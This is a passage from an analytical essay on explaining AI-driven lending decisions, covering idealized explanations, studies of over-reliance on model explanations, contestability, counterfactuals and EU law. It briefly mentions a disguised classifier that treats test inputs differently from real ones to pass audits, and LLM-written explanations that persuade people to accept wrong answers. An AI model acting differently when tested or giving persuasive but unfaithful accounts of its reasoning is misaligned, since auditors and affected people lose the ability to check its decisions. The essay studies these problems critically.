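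Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealization. It can make a model simple enough to grasp. It can also show what makes no difference, as the ideal gas law does by setting the attraction between molecules to zero. And it can leave out things that do make a difference, so that one pattern stands out. For example, a model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Biologists know this is far from true, but it lets them isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

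In a simplified account of the lender's model, each late payment might add 20 percentage points to the probability of refusal, each £1,000 of debt two points, and the covering letter nothing. A network with billions of weights doesn't actually compute its decisions this way. But if the account matches the model's behaviour on files like this one, an officer who uses it to predict verdicts and advise applicants has some understanding of the model's decisions.

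The "nothing" is hard to interpret because it could mean that the letter makes no difference, or that the letter matters but the method left it out to bring out the other factors. LIME also gives most weight to small changes, so the letter might matter only if someone rewrote it substantially. Physicists can interpret the zero in the gas law because they know where the law breaks down. A loan officer doesn't know where the simplified account breaks down, and Mittelstadt and colleagues object that a simplified model can mislead anyone who doesn't know its limits.

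Fleisher would hold these models to the same standards as scientific ones, such as how well they predict, and concedes that many current uses may fall short. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, likewise accepts that useful models contain falsehoods and tries to separate idealizations from deceptive explanations. This approach seems right. Fleisher has shown that an approximation can give understanding, but only testing can show whether the lender's does. The lender would need to tell its officers, for instance, that the account matched 92% of verdicts for debts under £20,000 and that nobody had tested it on larger debts.

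### Understanding the model and understanding the borrower

A loan officer could know why a model refused an applicant without knowing why that applicant would be likely to default, or the reverse, because the first question is about the model and the second is about the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that a model can help people understand the world even if they don't know in detail how it works. The main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about.

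A fully transparent model can have this problem. The economist Thomas Schelling simulated segregation by placing two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moving any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. The board ended up segregated. Anyone can follow each step, but the simulation showed only that mild preferences could segregate a city. Nobody knew whether they had done so anywhere until researchers studied people's actual preferences years later, and even then the evidence was limited.

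Sullivan compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy. Another predicts diseases from medical records, with weaker evidence behind it. It predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. That suggests the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.

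The last network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each man, it could tell a gay man from a straight one 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for the theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But the pictures also differed in grooming and pose, so we can learn almost nothing from the network's accuracy about where sexual orientation comes from.

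The same gap can exist in lending. A loan officer may know exactly how much the model penalises late payments and still not understand the risk of lending to an applicant who missed payments while in hospital, because figures on late payers in general may not apply to such people. To judge the model's reasons, the officer needs evidence about similar borrowers.

But good evidence for a link helps only if the model relies on that link. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes a study of neural networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of them relied on text printed on the image, its edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Doctors' knowledge of how Covid-19 affects the lungs can't justify a diagnosis based on shoulder position. Sullivan allows for this by requiring some high-level knowledge of what a network responds to, and suggests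 that saliency maps can provide it. But some of these maps barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights, so they may not provide that knowledge. Grote argues that doctors can't tell when to overrule a model unless they know which factors it uses, and the same is true of loan officers.

### Why this rather than that

The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed social science research on how people explain things to each other. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that this research suggests everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and they expect a few relevant causes, not all of them. The explanation takes place in a conversation, so the speaker can adapt it to what the listener already knows.

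The right explanation of a decision depends on what the user is comparing it with. Suppose three refused loan applicants, each with two late payments and heavy debts, ask the lender why. One asks why they were refused when most people get a loan, and the answer is the late payments. Another has a sister who got a loan despite also paying late twice. The answer for this applicant is the debts, because the sister has hardly any. The third got a loan from the same lender last year with an identical record, and the answer is that the lender has since tightened its policy. All three answers are true, but each answers only one applicant's question.

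In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that whether an explanation helps users understand a decision depends on what they know, what they want and how much time they have. Páez complains that computer scientists often design explanations for themselves. In one experiment, 51 graduate business students answered questions about credit scoring faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with decision trees or lists of rules.

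On this view, understanding also requires the ability to answer "what if" questions. Someone who has heard on television that greenhouse gases are warming the planet knows why it is warming, but doesn't understand why if they can't begin to say what a huge volcanic eruption would do to the temperature. Páez doubts that people can gain this ability just by changing a model's inputs and watching the output, because that gives them only weak generalisations. This objection is too strict for an applicant who wants to know how one change to their file would affect the decision, since rerunning the model would show them, but it is a fair warning to a lender that wants to know how the model will behave in a recession.

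An explanation can suit its audience perfectly and still be false. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a person who believes that vandals burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring. This person doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez replies that truth can't be a strict requirement, because an engineer can understand why a bridge collapsed using Newton's physics, which is technically false. But Newton's physics is very nearly right about bridges, and the engineer can use it to find the real cause. If a lender blames late payments for a refusal that depended on a postcode, the applicant is left with the wrong cause, as the homeowner was, and doesn't understand the decision.

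Another weakness of contrastive explanation is that people have to think of the right contrast. An applicant would discover the effect of the postcode by asking why the model refused them but approved someone two streets away with an otherwise identical file. They wouldn't think to ask this unless they already suspected that the postcode mattered.

### Clear models and missed mistakes

As Fleisher notes, philosophers largely agree that understanding is more than the "aha" feeling that often comes with it. Experiments with users show that the feeling and the understanding can differ widely, and that one ability can improve while another gets worse.

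In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The models behaved almost identically, but some used two facts about a flat and others used eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its output. Those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. However, they did not follow those estimates more closely, and people who saw a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from how unusual the flat was.

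The formula was short and correct, and participants could use it. It helped them predict the model's output but made them worse at noticing its mistakes, so a transparent model does not necessarily make a better safety check.

In a similar test, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Help from an accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if the model also marked the areas of the chest X-ray behind its diagnosis.

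The researchers also built biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When the models came with explanations that could have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The difference of about two points could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The explanations did little or nothing to prevent over-reliance, which means following a model's advice when that advice is wrong.

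### Explanations for right and wrong answers

A doctor has to work out what a heat map means, but a language model can produce a fluent argument for its answer, which could make over-reliance worse. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with people who couldn't easily check the answers themselves. They showed high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

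Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only DeepSeek-R1's answers. Each of the other four also saw one kind of explanation: the model's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A different language model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered.

| What participants saw besides the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful |
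|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures show a weaker effect. People who saw the chain of thought accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, and considerably more right ones. In every group given an explanation, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was wider than in the group given none, so the explanations seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But they helped only a little, as even the best groups judged only 60.4% of answers correctly, when guessing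 would give 50%.

The two-sided arguments are promising because the group that saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance alone would often produce a seven-point difference between groups. The lender's model is also unlikely to be wrong half the time, and an officer who sees one wrong verdict in twenty may be less alert than someone who has reason to doubt every answer.

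The last column of the table shows how often participants felt that an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided argument scored highest, although another model wrote it after DeepSeek-R1 had answered and it could not describe how DeepSeek-R1 reached that answer. The chain of thought, which DeepSeek-R1 itself produced while working out its answer, scored lowest.

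Participants also accepted more answers, but judged them less accurately, when they found the chain of thought helpful. They accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly when they found it helpful, compared with 36% and 67% when they found it unhelpful. A lender that asks its officers to rate explanations, as the Hong Kong banks did with credit assessments, could therefore end up choosing the explanations that make officers least critical.

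According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they were shown sources or when the explanation contained inconsistencies. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

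*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a small experiment in which 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party should trust another, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. This shows that explanations can help people do a task, but if the model was usually right, the volunteers could have improved just by agreeing with it. Testing whether people have learned to spot the model's wrong answers requires an experiment that includes many of them.

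### Explaining a ruling to the person who lost

Loan officers and doctors can overrule a model, but the person affected can only accept the decision or challenge it. Explanations influence that choice too. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none.

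ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, reports the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Most of the effect on trust was associated with people's feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

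The press release presents this as good news for courts, and it may be, since people who lose a case deserve respect and needless appeals waste their time and money. But a general explanation of how an AI works lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the ruling itself (0.93 points). The general explanation tells people very little about whether the ruling in their own case was right, so most of the drop probably did not come from people examining the reasons and finding them sound.

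Whether fewer appeals are a success depends on who stops appealing. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% appeal, whether or not their ruling was correct. If explanations reduce this to 45% in both groups, courts hear 135 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but 15 people who should have won also give up. A good explanation would affect the two groups differently. It might persuade 600 of the 900 people with correct rulings not to appeal, while showing 80 of the other 100 where the court went wrong.

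The Dublin study measured trust and intentions in an imagined case, so it can't show which of these would happen. A bank or court can't tell either if it looks only at whether complaints are falling. Lipton distinguished feeling at ease with a system from trust that the system deserves, and a polite explanation can put people at ease with a system that doesn't deserve their trust.

### Explanations people can act on

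Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging a language model's explanations by their actionability, meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and act effectively. To test this with loan officers, researchers could compare decisions made with and without the explanations, measuring accuracy, time, workload, and how often officers overrule the model when it was right. Actionability is a better standard than whether people like an explanation, and it fits the four tests, which all concern what a person can do.

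Explanations must be faithful as well as actionable, they argue, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". A faithful explanation may still be too technical to use, so they want language models to translate the output of other explanation methods into ordinary prose. They would check the translation, because a language model may leave out causes or invent them.

The condition is in some tension with another of their suggestions, which is to treat a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, not as accounts of how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's notes and doesn't need to know whether the model relied on it. The same is true of the radiologist who follows up a shadow highlighted by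 a saliency map.

Whether an explanation has to be faithful seems to depend on what the user does with it. If the model's explanation includes the fact that both late payments fell in the same spring, the officer can phone the applicant, learn about the hospital stay and reconsider. This is sensible even if the dates had no effect on the model. But if the applicant reads that their debts were too high, they may spend a year paying off £3,500 before applying again. If the model really refused them because of their postcode, they will be refused again.

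## Explanations that let a person contest a decision

Recourse is what a person can change about themselves to get a different decision. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan might pay off £3,500 of debt and reapply. Contestability is the person's ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it corrected. The same applicant might contest the refusal by proving that one of the late payments on their record belongs to a stranger with the same name.

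Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation by what the person believes about the decision. People who seek recourse after being refused a loan accept that the lender judged them correctly, and the change they make should improve their chances of repaying as well as of getting the loan. People who contest the refusal maintain that they would have repaid without changing anything.

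Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that improving an application and contesting a decision also require different facts. An applicant can act on advice about debts, but complaints often rest on things nobody can change, such as age or race. One explanation will therefore rarely serve both purposes. A lender also has little reason to hide how people can become better borrowers, but it may not want to give them evidence of its own mistakes.

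The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations because they need them for "informed self-advocacy", which includes planning around the rules and contesting decisions. Huang and Grote describe critics who reply that such a right would hold algorithms to a stricter standard than institutions have ever met. Others doubt that people without training in statistics could use the explanations.

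Counterfactual explanations seem to avoid much of this criticism. A lender can generate one easily without opening the black box, and nearly anyone can understand "you would have been approved with £3,500 less debt". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who made the case for counterfactuals in 2017, expected them to help people contest decisions as well as change future ones. Counterfactuals have since become the standard method for recourse, but the papers from 2026 give good reasons to doubt that they work as well for contesting decisions.

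### Three decisions about one person

Freiesleben and colleagues first define what makes a decision wrong. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if not. Let x be the applicant's true details, x̃ the details on file, and τ the probability of repayment that the lender requires. A decision of 1 means approval, and a decision of 0 means refusal.

| Decision | Definition | What it depends on |
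|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y | Whether this applicant would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | p(x), the true probability that someone with details x repays |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | p̂(x̃), the model's estimate from the details on file |

A decision is normatively contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d*, and epistemically contestable if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x).

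The logistic regression gave the applicant a 75% probability of repayment, and the lender required 80%, so it refused the loan. If 83% of people with the same details actually repay, the model underestimated the applicant's chance of repaying, and the refusal is epistemically wrong. If the true figure is 77%, the refusal is epistemically correct, but it is still normatively wrong if the applicant is one of the 77% who would have repaid. Nobody can know at the time whether the applicant would have repaid, and nobody will find out later, because the lender never made the loan.

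"Normatively correct" means only that the decision fits the lender's aim of lending to people who will repay. An applicant who thinks that 0.80 is too strict, or that postcodes should never count, has an ethical complaint, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. They expect most disputes to be settled by negotiation rather than in court, and a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own standards.

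### An error somewhere nearby

Many people have hoped that applicants could use explanations to catch a model's mistakes. If an explanation conflicts with common sense, the model is probably wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a conflict in a decision tree they trained on 800 German credit records. The tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the tree's output for similar cases, also showed that asking for more money improved this person's chances.

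If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision and get different ones, the model must be wrong about at least one of them. But the mistake may have been approving the loan of 1,382 rather than refusing the one of 1,344, so the different decisions don't prove that the refusal was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for anchors. An anchor is a set of conditions under which a model almost always gives the same decision in nearby cases, such as "two late payments and debts above 40% of income". They also construct an example in which each method reveals a real error even though the decision is correct. Suppose an applicant's only detail, x, is their true probability of repaying, and the lender requires more than 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise, so it gives the best applicants the same low estimates as the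 worst.

| Applicant's x | Model's estimate | What the explanation reveals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Counterfactual: an applicant at 0.26 would be approved | Refused, correctly |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | LIME: a higher x lowers the estimate | Approved, correctly |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | Anchor: the model approves everyone from 0.26 to 0.74, including some below 0.5 | Approved, correctly |

LIME provides the weakest evidence of the three. Near the applicant at 0.60, the model's estimates are wrong but all its decisions are right. A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct rule shows at least that some nearby decision is wrong. But most models make some errors, so a lender could admit this and still stand by the refusal.

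The argument about anchors is less convincing than the other two, because the rule that the model breaks is to refuse anyone below 0.5, and it doesn't cover the applicant at 0.55. If a correct rule does cover an applicant and the model decides the other way, the decision is wrong by definition, and the applicant can contest it with the rule alone, without an anchor. This could matter a lot with a language model, because the lender's rules are in the prompt. If the lending policy is to approve anyone with debts below half their income and no more than two late payments, the applicant qualifies, and the policy is the best evidence against the refusal.

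### Who chooses the counterfactual

Huang and Grote think a counterfactual is sometimes enough to justify demanding a new decision. If a rejected job applicant learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white, they have a strong case, whatever their chances of doing the job well. This doesn't contradict Freiesleben and colleagues, because the complaint is about discrimination, not accuracy.

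Many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, so the difficulty is getting the right one. The loan applicant might have succeeded with less debt, one fewer late payment or a different postcode. A lender that discloses only the debt gives a true explanation but withholds the role of the postcode. Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this "explanation hacking".

Checking each suspicious detail separately may not be enough either. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. Three characteristics with one alternative each give seven combinations of changes to test, and ten give 1,023.

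Some counterfactuals are useful only to people who know what to look for. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whose rejections for low-skill jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests. It would have helped Behm to know that a better test result would have led to an interview. But he would also have had to show that his low score was due to bipolar disorder, and that the disorder had little to do with the job.

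In their invented medical example, a model predicts that a vegan is at high risk of chronic fatigue, which is reasonable because vegan diets are often low in iron. But this patient has a blood disorder that causes too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply. The loan applicant could similarly argue that late payments, which generally predict default, might not do so when someone made them while in the hospital.

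### Three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself: disagreement among equally good models, wrong data, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

A lender usually has many ways to build a model, and some of its choices are arbitrary. Suppose it trains 100 models by the same process and they perform equally well, but 65 would refuse this applicant and 35 would approve. Whatever the right decision is, a good part of these models get it wrong. If approval is right, 65% are wrong, and if refusal is right, 35% are. So the probability that a model picked at random is wrong about this applicant is at least 35%:

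P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is useful, but it can't show that the refusal was a mistake. The bound never exceeds 50%, and it describes how reliably the lender's way of choosing a model works for this applicant, not which models are right. If all 100 models agreed, the bound would be zero, but they could still all be wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision. Disagreement among models seems to be the first kind, although Freiesleben and colleagues present it as a possible ground for reversal.

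A lender can't train 100 language models, but the same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one model, since it requires only a random procedure and a fixed right answer. At a temperature of 0.7, the lender's model refuses this file in about 64% of runs. Whichever decision is right, the model is wrong about this applicant in at least 36% of runs. The lender can measure the refusal rate in minutes, and few applicants who knew it would accept a refusal as final.

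An applicant has a much stronger case when the data is wrong. If the applicant proves that one of the two late payments is someone else's, the logistic regression gives 0.84 instead of 0.75, which is enough for approval. The lender can't then defend the refusal without questioning its own model. To argue this, applicants need to see the data on file and find out what the model would decide with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access. A counterfactual would reveal the error only by luck, for example if it gave "no more than one late payment" as the condition for approval and the applicant knew they had only one.

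An applicant can contest a decision with overlooked evidence when the data are correct but incomplete. The logistic regression, for example, has no input for a hospital stay. Suppose that 75% of people with the applicant's debts, late payments and account age repay, but that 88% do if their late payments happened while they were in hospital. The refusal is then epistemically correct given the three facts the model uses, but wrong once the hospital stay is included. The applicant has to persuade the lender that the 88% is realistic, because the model can't calculate it.

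Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the models make the best possible use of it. As stated, the result holds only for a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a lender that requires at least an 80% chance of repayment approves 1,000 people, of whom 81% repay, so it makes 190 mistakes. New evidence splits them into 500 people with an 87% chance of repaying and 500 with a 75% chance. The lender now refuses the second group, and its mistakes rise to 440, because 65 people in the first group default and 375 in the second would have repaid. The lender is still better off, because its 80% threshold implies that it considers a default four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims, but it can hurt borrowers as a group. It is more likely to help people who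 contest a refusal, since they choose which facts to submit.

The covering letter given to the language model already mentions the hospital stay, so the applicant's complaint would be that the model gave it no weight. The lender can test this by running the file again with the mention of the stay removed.

### Rights to evidence

The lender holds all this evidence. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that affected people need a right to evidence, because an explanation alone doesn't let them check anything. Someone who learns that their debts were too high for their income still can't tell whether the lender calculated the ratio correctly, or whether a lower ratio would have changed the decision.

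Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. In the cases with a final outcome, people with some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while people without access succeeded in 1 of 11. The four people who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

The gap is too large to ignore, but it probably exaggerates how much access helps. Stewart acknowledges that claimants with strong cases are more likely to get access. In borderline cases, Stewart counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are also more likely to win. Stewart coded all the cases alone, and the number of lost cases without access is 10 in one table and 12 in another. Even with full access, claimants in six cases against online platforms lost because US law shields platforms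 from liability for what their users post.

Stewart proposes that anyone affected by an adverse decision should be able to submit up to 50 altered copies of their file to the model version that made the decision. In one invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when 0.60 is needed. Changing the graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, but would not automatically have to reverse the decision. Huang and Grote suggest something similar, with a case worker to help people decide what to test. They accept a limit on the number of queries, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people.

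These proposals need adjusting for language models. Stewart would let people appeal if a change to the file reverses the outcome. The lender's model reverses its decision in about a third of runs even when the file stays the same, so a single reversal is almost no evidence that the altered detail mattered. Using the 50 queries to run two versions of the file 25 times each would not help much, because the difference between the two refusal rates would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A better rule would have the lender run each version several hundred times and report its refusal rate.

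A dishonest company could also treat test files differently from real ones, as Slack and colleagues' disguised classifier did. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests with changes the company doesn't expect.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, for instance when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

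Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, it cited trade secrets.

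The company gave CK a score showing very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the assessment it had sent to the phone company led that company to turn CK down as unable to afford €10 a month. The Viennese court that referred the case worried that the right to information would be worthless if companies could supply false information and nobody could check it.

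The Court held that CK could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. A company can't avoid the duty by pointing out how complex its system is. If the real assessment differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet also has to explain the difference.

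The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation, so one that sounds reasonable but does not describe how the company reached the result would not meet the standard. The Court linked this to contestability, since people can't effectively challenge a decision without understanding the reasons that led to it.

But the Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not specify who chooses which data to vary, so a lender could meet this standard with a counterfactual about the applicant's debts that helps them reapply but gives them no grounds to object.

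The Court ruled that a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because the interests must be weighed case by case.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an officer confirm each refusal. The Court made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. For consumer loans, Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) goes further and applies whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated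 processing of personal data. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses a loan has to tell the consumer, where applicable, that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

The same article creates a problem for the applicant who was in hospital. It bars lenders from using the special categories of data defined in the GDPR, which include health data, to assess creditworthiness. The rule protects people from lenders who would hold an illness against them, but here the illness is the applicant's best argument. The directive also gives applicants the right to express their point of view, and it isn't clear what a lender should do when that point of view consists of health data. The lender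 might be able to accept that the late payments had a temporary cause without recording the cause.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. When a decision with significant effects relies on a high-risk AI system, the person affected is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) concludes that it adds nothing for credit, because the directive already provides such a right. It may matter more for job applicants. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, which may also delay the practical effect of this right.

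US lenders must also give specific reasons, such as a high debt-to-income ratio, when they refuse credit. But as Stewart notes, these reasons don't let the consumer check the calculation or test whether a correction would change the result.

### Whether a justification is enough

Górski argues that the law should require a justification instead of a technical explanation. A technical explanation describes how the model produced its result, while a justification gives reasons why the result is right, based on the facts of the case, the contract and the law. A judge has to write a judgment whose reasons hold up, but isn't expected to report their brain activity or mood during the trial. Górski thinks a bank should have to justify its decisions in the same way.

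Górski supports this with earlier studies in which lawyers and tax specialists struggled to use the output of explanation methods. They were used to working with facts and chains of argument but received texts with highlighted passages. Borrowers would probably fare no better with a list of SHAP scores. According to Górski, a company that provides such scores complies with the law only formally.

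This is right about what borrowers need to read. It also addresses whether the lender's reasons are fair to someone who was ill, which a faithful explanation leaves out.

A justification can be sound even though it had nothing to do with the decision. Suppose the language model refuses an applicant because of a postcode where most residents belong to an ethnic minority. The applicant also has two late payments and high debts, so it is easy to write a respectable justification for the refusal. An applicant from another postcode with the same finances gets the loan, and no one has to justify that. Each decision looks fine by itself, and the discrimination is visible only when the two are compared. Górski suggests that language models could write the justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to reduce mistakes. The rules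 might keep false facts out of the text, but they would not reveal that the postcode decided the case.

The comparison with judges is also less helpful than it seems. People can appeal a judgment to other judges, who reconsider the case and can overturn the judgment if they find its reasons wrong. A bank that writes a justification after its model has decided may not intend to change the decision if the justification is weak. The justification would then not meet Lipton's second condition for a contestable explanation, that refuting it can change the outcome.

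A justification therefore can't replace an account of what the model did, at least under the standard in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. It works much better as part of a review. If a loan officer sets the model's answer aside, reads the file and decides again, the officer's reasons are the basis for the new decision, to the extent that people's stated reasons ever are. The directive gives consumers the right to request such a review. Its usefulness depends on whether the officer starts afresh or looks for reasons to agree with the model.

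### What the lender could honestly say

Suppose the lender that uses a language model is in the EU, and the applicant asks how it reached its decision. The lender can describe the procedure fully. It can provide a copy of the file, name the model and its version, and summarise the instructions and lending policy in the prompt. It can also disclose that the software draws each verdict at random according to the model's probabilities, and say whether an officer reviewed the refusal.

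The principles behind the refusal are harder to identify. The lending policy contains the principles the lender wanted the model to apply, but the model may not have applied them. The lender can pass on the model's three written reasons if it labels them as model-generated text, but it can't honestly present them as the reasons for the refusal without testing them. Anthropic's tracing methods require access to the model's internals, which a lender that rents a closed model doesn't have, and even with access they give a satisfying account of only some prompts.

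What the lender can do is rerun the file with changes. Here are some invented results, with 400 runs for each version:

| Version of the file | Refused |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 64% |
| One late payment instead of two | 31% |
| Debts £3,500 lower | 38% |
| Hospital stay removed from the letter | 65% |
| Postcode from a richer area | 41% |

With 400 runs, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about three percentage points. The late payments, the debts and the postcode clearly mattered, and there is no sign that the hospital stay did. This explanation is true of the model that made the decision, fits on half a page, and can be understood by the applicant. It doesn't show how the model combined these facts, but it is probably as close to the principles "actually applied" as a lender can get without seeing inside the model.

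The applicant can use the first three rows to decide what to change before reapplying. The last two give grounds to contest the refusal, because they show that the applicant's explanation had no effect on the decision and that where they live counted against them. A lender that wanted to avoid a challenge could send only the first three rows without saying anything false. For the results to support a challenge, the applicant or a regulator needs to help choose which versions the lender runs.

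The lender also has to keep the means to run these tests. If the developer withdraws that version of the model a month after the refusal, nobody can repeat the test. The Court's solution for trade secrets doesn't help, because the lender can't hand over weights it never had. The lender could describe its procedure but would have little evidence of the principles the model applied, and the system's complexity would not excuse the lender. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that it may be questionable for a company to automate a decision at all if it can't give people what they need to contest it.

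## Whether opaque models should be used in high-stakes decisions

A lender that can't explain well enough why its model rejects applicants has two options. It could use only models that people can read, which need no separate explanation. Or it could test an opaque model thoroughly and rely on the results, as doctors do with drugs whose workings nobody understands. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for readable models, and the philosopher Alex John London argues for relying on tested accuracy.

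### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, starts from the premise that post-hoc explanations must be wrong in some cases because they only approximate the black box. If an explanation matches the model's output 90% of the time, a loan officer can't tell whether the current applicant belongs to the other 10%.

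An explanation can also match a model's output and still identify the wrong causes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, of racial bias. Its reporters had fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores and found that race helped predict the scores even after they controlled for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these records, and that COMPAS seems to use them in a more complicated way than the reporters' model could represent. The reporters' model could therefore have given weight to race even if COMPAS did not use it.

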